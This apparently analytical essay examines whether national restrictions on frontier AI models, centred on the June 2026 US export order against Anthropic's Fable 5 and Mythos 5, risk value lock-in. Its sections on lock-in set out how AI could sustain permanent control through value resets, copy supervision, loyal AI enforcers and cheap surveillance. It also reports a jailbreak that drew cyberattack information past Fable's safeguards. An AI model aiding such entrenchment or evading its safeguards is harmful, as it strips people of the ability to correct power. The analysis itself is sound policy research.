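# National gating of frontier AI models and the risk of value lock-in

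## What it means to gate a frontier model and to lock in values

National gating of frontier AI models means that one state limits who may use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Value lock-in means that one set of values, or the institutions that carry them, persists for an extremely long time and people can hardly change it. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for every customer to comply (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government lifted the order within three weeks, and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Such restrictions may keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, and they may slow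 a race between developers. They may also let one country, or a few companies inside it, fix values and institutions for everybody else. How serious that risk is depends on what a gate controls and on what would have to happen before any set of values became permanent.

### What a gate can act on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its weights are the very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers and alter it by training it further. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access, in which users send requests over the internet and the developer's computers send back only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, which is also how NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, defined "widely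 available" weights in a 2024 report. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, described a range of access levels, from fully closed models through hosted access, access through a programming interface, and permission to fine-tune (to train the model further on one's own data) to downloadable weights.

A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, refuse requests, or cut off one or all customers within hours. When people run the weights on their own machines, the developer loses most of its ability to monitor use, as NTIA observed. Nobody can recall weights after release, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes of open-weight models in general. A gate on the model itself therefore has to apply before the weights are released.

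Governments can also intervene earlier in the chain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the points where they could do so. They could control the machines and materials for making advanced chips, the factories, the finished chips and the data centres that house them. They could also secure model weights, limit open release or require "structured access", which means controlled use by a selected group. Finally, they could track key researchers, guard research findings as secrets or prohibit some lines of research. The paper also rates how ready each tool is. Structured access, limits on open release and tracking chip shipments through manufacturers face no technical hurdle. Securing weights against theft still needs significant work, and there are no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or models that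 users cannot fine-tune.

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want these tools for a coordinated worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, and they name authoritarian lock-in as one of the dangers a halt should prevent. A single state could use most of the same tools to protect its own lead. The law may lag behind the technology. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the June order was new in treating remote use of a hosted model as an export.

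### Who decides

Developers gate their own products. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first released it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees such choices, but the restriction itself is a matter of record.

Unilateral national gating is a decision by one state alone that keeps people or organisations outside that state from using a model. Only a producer state, meaning one that hosts frontier developers, can do this effectively. In practice, that means the United States or China. An excluded state is one whose people can lose access through another state's decision. They cannot vote out the government that made the rule, as voters in a democratic producer state can.

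Several states could also decide together. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries with fixed, weighted votes. For frontier models, this remains a proposal.

Some restrictions involve both a government and a company. In June 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried interprets such episodes as a contest between governments and companies over who sets the terms of access. Fried notes that a company that may withdraw its model from a state's armed forces has something close to a veto over state action. If the state may direct the company, foreign customers depend on the decisions of a government in which they have no representation.

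### What counts as lock-in

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea of value lock-in with the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which uses the term for an event that makes one system of values last for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which sets as it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious that history follows this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", that society is plastic now, and that people today can shape its future values.

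The definition also leaves unclear whether values are locked in when a ruling group could change course at any time but never wants to. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats this as one of the central cases of lock-in, but definitions that require an inescapable state exclude it. The essay prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), under which a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and none is likely ever to adopt values from outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* is concerned with timescales of at least millions of years.

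On this account, lock-in comes in degrees, because there is no set threshold for how much uncertainty has to disappear. Lock-in also differs from power concentration, in which the ability to decide outcomes shifts to fewer people or bodies. A world dictator might reflect at length or later give power away, but MacAskill argues that a dictator has both the motive and the means to avoid such reflection and keep power.

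### How AI could remove the causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues ask what brought past regimes down, and whether those causes would still operate once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their question is a response to sceptics, who may think that no empire or creed will last a million years because none has come close so far.

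Death and succession are the most obvious causes. A new leader may want something different from the old one, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last. How much this matters is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

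An AI system does not age, and its operators can copy it exactly. Digital copies do suffer errors, but redundancy quickly makes them rare. If each stored copy of a bit has an independent one in a hundred chance of flipping, and the system uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Redundancy also works for computation. A task of *w* operations needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w* when the machine corrects its errors, which is practical even for an enormous *w*. Errors would no longer be independent if an earthquake or a meteor struck, so an institution would keep copies on several continents.

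Such an institution also preserves more than a text. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a modern moral dilemma, but a stored mind, whether an AI or an emulated human brain, could answer new questions for as long as the hardware lasts. MacAskill applies this to a constitution whose drafters train an AGI to enforce the text, store the weights in many places, and reload the original whenever they suspect that later versions have departed from it. Consulting the original AGI would be like asking Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

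A harder problem is that minds change. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, and whole societies shift with their technology: farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that its values could move as it learns, because values may be tangled up with everything else in its cognition. They suggest several safeguards:

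- The institution resets systems often to a state that it has tested.
- Fresh copies, which have had no time to drift, supervise the more experienced ones.
- For important decisions, many copies of the original receive the facts in different orders and then compare their judgements.

If an argument still unsettled every copy, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from it, or even stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Stopping inquiry shows how ugly perfect stability might be, since the method would prevent the correction of mistakes as well as drift.

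AI could also help rulers prevent rebellion. Rulers fall when soldiers and police stop obeying, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. Surveillance would also be cheap. Finnveden and colleagues calculated that, at 2022 prices, computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about ten dollars an hour to rent, and they expected the price to fall. A dominant institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for parts of space beyond its reach, so it might not need to watch everyone all the time.

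Outside rivals are the remaining cause. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Rivals can also have a subtler influence. In Caplan's account, Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Stable AI does not by itself remove rivals, but they stop mattering if one institution dominates the world or, as MacAskill adds in the 2025 essay, if defence becomes so much easier than attack that several powers can each hold what they have indefinitely.

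### Which conditions the argument needs

Lock-in requires that AGI exist and that its builders can solve the alignment problem, which means giving it goals that it reliably pursues. Finnveden and colleagues think a relatively easy version of the solution would be enough. Human-level systems would suffice, and a dominant institution could use slow and costly methods because it could forbid competitors to use anything faster. If alignment fails, they think misaligned AI is more likely to end up in control than ordinary human politics is to continue.

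The institution also needs uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while, and a lasting aim to keep it. The authors assume this dominance rather than predict it. They discuss whether lock-in would be feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to try it. They are confident that information could be preserved and disruption resisted, but less confident that drift could be prevented. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with alien civilisations.

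Lock-in could happen in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to make another twenty likely, and then uses those twenty to arrange forty more. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the essay is right, the decisive moment could come long before any technology for permanent control exists.

The economist Robin Hanson rejects much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to the book, he notes that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values change, and that software rots even though it does not die. He also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate, protected part of itself. These objections weaken any argument from immortality alone, but they are less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, who propose resets and supervision to correct drift in individual systems.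 Unlike a city's founders, an AI system can be restored from a backup. Hanson's objection about takeover is stronger. He finds only one of the book's routes to world dominance even remotely adequate, a sudden leap by one AI system past the rest of humanity, and he thinks such a leap unlikely. In his later essay, MacAskill replies that growth in AI capability could itself accelerate, so that even a small lead soon became decisive. The case for lock-in therefore depends heavily on how large a lead one actor can gain and how long it lasts, both of which the gating of frontier models could affect.

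### Values, institutions and the balance between states

Discussions of AI and lock-in often run together three things that could become permanent.

The values that could be locked in include those that developers train into a model. Companies write these down in a document, sometimes called a constitution or a model specification, and train the model to follow it. These values are now easy to replace because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. They would become permanent only if the holder wanted to keep them and nobody else could force a change.

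Forethought's note on world government expects the governing board of the first AGI project to make the final decisions about what the system's constitution means and when to amend it. If the project belongs to a company, the system may in effect answer to the company's chief executive. The note therefore prefers governments to companies, and several governments to one. It supports a coalition of democracies by calculating that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a crude measure of moral diversity, because a head count does not show how much the values of the people left out differ from those of the people included.

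The distribution of power between states could also become permanent. MacAskill compares a future in which the United States becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives with one in which China does. Even if the winner's form of government changed greatly over the centuries, which country won could still affect how good the long-run future is. If defence had a strong advantage over attack, the initial division of territory and resources could persist without any state becoming dominant.

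These outcomes can occur separately. Two states might freeze the balance of power between them by treaty while their citizens kept changing their own laws and morals. A company with no outside oversight might train a model to represent many moral traditions fairly, but could later train it to do something else. Restrictions also affect these outcomes differently. Withholding chips mainly affects the balance between states, while a rule on hosted access determines who may use a model whose values the developer has already chosen.

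### Why lock-in counts as a catastrophe, and whether good values are an exception

Finnveden and colleagues class the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, because it could ruin most of the future's value even if nobody died. Well-meaning people could also lock in bad values. MacAskill argues in his 2022 book that the abolition of slavery may not have been inevitable, and an institution able to preserve the prevailing values of 1700 would have preserved slavery. People today presumably hold some views that their descendants would be right to reject. Under lock-in, those descendants might never reject them, particularly if the people in power could design the preferences of later generations.

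Lock-in is worse when malevolent people hold power. In a 2025 essay, MacAskill writes that people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is a personal judgement, but it explains why some researchers give lock-in as much attention as survival.

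Finnveden and colleagues see a case for locking in some things, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Without any lasting protection, a worse group might eventually take over and lock in its own values. MacAskill explains that lock-in can be tempting because leaving the question of values open can look reckless to someone who fears a future fascist regime. But a fascist who fears liberal democracy can reason the same way.

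In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill prefers open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is coming anyway, but he adds that removing the risk of lock-in altogether "is even better" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). His ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps many centuries long, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral argument.

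Even that requires some permanence. Under what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, people must fix some institutions and ideas in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson considers this the most dangerous part of the programme, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect the reflection could also entrench itself. As a partial remedy, Forethought's note proposes an explicitly interim arrangement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. The members would have to keep enough power to insist on that renegotiation, since by MacAskill's reasoning a government secure for ten years can use that time to secure its power for the next twenty.

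## How governments restricted access to frontier models in 2025 and 2026

US export controls on AI began with chips. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration made the first attempt to extend them to model weights with the AI Diffusion Framework, which lasted four months. The framework required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but did not restrict open-weight models. It also sorted countries into three tiers. It gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped how many most other countries could buy, and shut out China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo.

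The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, Commerce dropped its plan to add an entry for model weights to its list of controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that officials would ordinarily have used that entry when they wanted to restrict a model a year later.

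Official US policy was still to spread American AI among friendly states. In July 2025 Trump created a programme that bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies and partners, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The government reviews export licences faster for companies it selects for the programme.

### Project Glasswing and Executive Order 14409

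The next restriction came from a developer, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Anthropic, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it limited access because the software industry needed time to prepare, according to the software developer Simon Willison's summary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

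In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June the company went ahead with a larger expansion, adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 original partners. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

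Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly because the White House AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a review that developers may join voluntarily. It works as follows:

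- Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
- The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

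Agencies had until 1 August to build this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

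Under one clause of the executive order, its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. The clause applies only to that section, and ten days after the signing, Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable into giving information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

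On Friday morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

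Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to any foreign person. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties. Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a bank in London, a visiting student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

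The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody and left its older models running. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials originally intended to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while the government assessed them, and that Britain and Europe were not the target. Nolan writes that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

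### Competing explanations for the order

Both sides agree that the immediate dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", a remark Bracy repeats in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release.

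Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model the company tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company had a large commercial stake in these conclusions, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

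Other reports link the controls to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It remained unclear which group it was or how officials had learned this. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company bars use of its products from within China.

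*South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials had reviewed and approved a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more but did not name them for several days, during which the administration began to consider export controls. The list turned out to include a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. Anthropic cut off its access days before the June order. These numbers do not match Anthropic's figures for Glasswing, but if the account is broadly right, officials were considering export controls before anyone showed them the jailbreak.

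In the letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security agencies, perhaps within weeks. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed from an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House.

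Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused terms allowing the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was the first US company to receive that label, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The jailbreak is the best documented of these causes because both sides have described it on the record. The reports about China rely largely on unnamed officials.

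### The refusal to exempt allies and the return of the models

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Washington to exempt British citizens and companies. City AM, citing the Telegraph, quotes a source who gave this "zero chance" and reports that any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide. A New York Post story, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), quotes an administration official who called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical". The official's view fits a concern about the model's safeguards, which would be just as weak for users in allied countries, but it fits less well with an order that left the model legal for any American. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access within days.

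At the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, several delegations discussed with Lutnick a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Reuters reported the discussions, citing three diplomatic sources (Jerusalem Post, 2026). The summit produced no agreement on it. Foreign politicians drew conclusions about their countries' dependence on American suppliers, and some called for models of their own.

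Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to the letter, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies and large companies. Companies in allied countries still could not use the model. The letter did not mention Fable.

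On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a BIS evaluation of the models' current risk. Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and said that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos stayed restricted, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which domestic and foreign partners would regain access.

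Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before release. It committed to telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, dedicating staff and computing power to joint research, and working towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick had already written on 26 June that the company would cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

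### How export law came to cover hosted access

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology that leave the United States. The regulations also cover the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS usually publishes a list of the items it controls, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that certain transactions now need a licence. Lutnick used this kind of "is informed" letter.

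The letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied this requirement to foreign persons from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

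This framework does not easily cover hosted access, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are all still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release. If BIS now takes the opposite view, many companies that sell AI services over the internet could need licences for foreign customers or even foreign staff.

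Commerce could answer that hosted access lets outsiders copy a model through distillation, by training their own model on its outputs, so enough outputs amount to the technology itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this and compares the outputs to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, though with great effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a deemed export.

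The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a way around the problem. A single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item, and the user would clearly have received it. But Lutnick's letter named the models and listed no such items. Sanctions law, which the Treasury enforces, already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

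Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that authority. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice procedures in the 2018 act, and whether freely available models had the same capabilities. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. An ordinary licence application, by contrast, also goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

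On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but kept its interpretation of the law. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order.

### GPT-5.6, customer lists and an unpublished framework

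OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos. It had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" towards a broader release within weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also describes the limit as a request from Washington. OpenAI thus agreed to roughly the same restrictions that a legal order had imposed on Anthropic. Officials had also told reporters that no model then on the market matched Mythos, but that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

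The government's role in choosing customers grew quickly. In April it objected to one of Anthropic's plans, but the company still expanded the programme in June. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had attached its own list of permitted organisations to a letter. Developers also continued to run their own access schemes. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions, including Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

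The administration had still not published its review framework by mid-October, more than two months after the deadline in the executive order. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). By comparison, the EU's AI Act sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

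Whether other governments could receive models mattered in practice to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. US officials asked that the institute not receive models, but reportedly reversed the request in October. The institute still worked with its US counterpart, CAISI, in the meantime, and on 23 July they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the assessment in detail.

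### China's filing system

China controls models mainly by deciding what its own public may use. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the mainland public a service capable of shaping public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public.

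China's filing rules restrict what people in China can use and do not regulate customers abroad, whereas the American order in June restricted what foreigners could use and, in principle, let Americans keep access. China does have a law for controlling technology exports. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to transfer abroad, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

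Chinese developers were still releasing model weights openly in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and planned to release its full weights by 27 July, less than a month after the US government lifted its controls on Fable.

### Talks with China and the request on cryptography

The United States and China also held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said both had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stressed in its account that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions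 made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found with AI. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Unlike the June directive, which concerned who could use a finished product, the NSA's request concerned what the developers themselves could investigate and who would learn the results.

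## The case that restricting access reduces misuse and racing

US officials justified the June order by the harm that hostile users could do with Fable and Mythos. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the worry behind such restrictions in its most general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

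Nuclear weapons turned out grey because they are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have any. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks people would have destroyed many cities, because in a large population a few would have wanted to, whether out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

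Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups on their territory from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people and governments have widely differing motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

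A technology's danger depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm one use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions.

Bostrom considers restricting access to materials and equipment a very good defence against some threats, but useless against those whose ingredients are widely available. It works best early, while a technology still needs rare skills or machines, and it gives society time to prepare more durable defences. He proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines, which closely resembles hosted access to AI models. Frontier models are at a similar early stage as long as few organisations can train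 them and the weights stay private.

Bostrom looks to intensive surveillance and strong global governance for lasting protection. He accepts that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide this governance. But he also warns that the remedy risks lock-in, because a world order with a "single point of failure" could end political progress if a pernicious ideology captured it.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

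Suppose that *n* people or organisations hold a dangerous capability, and that each has a probability *p* of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none misuses it that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, this chance is 1 per cent with one holder, just under 10 per cent with ten, 63 per cent with a hundred and over 99 per cent with five hundred. The risk also accumulates over time, so the chance of misuse is the same for ten holders over ten years as for a hundred holders over one year.

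A dangerous model could be released even if no developer is malicious. If several developers could each publish its weights, and each tried honestly to judge whether that was wise, the one who most underestimated the danger would decide for everybody. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse".

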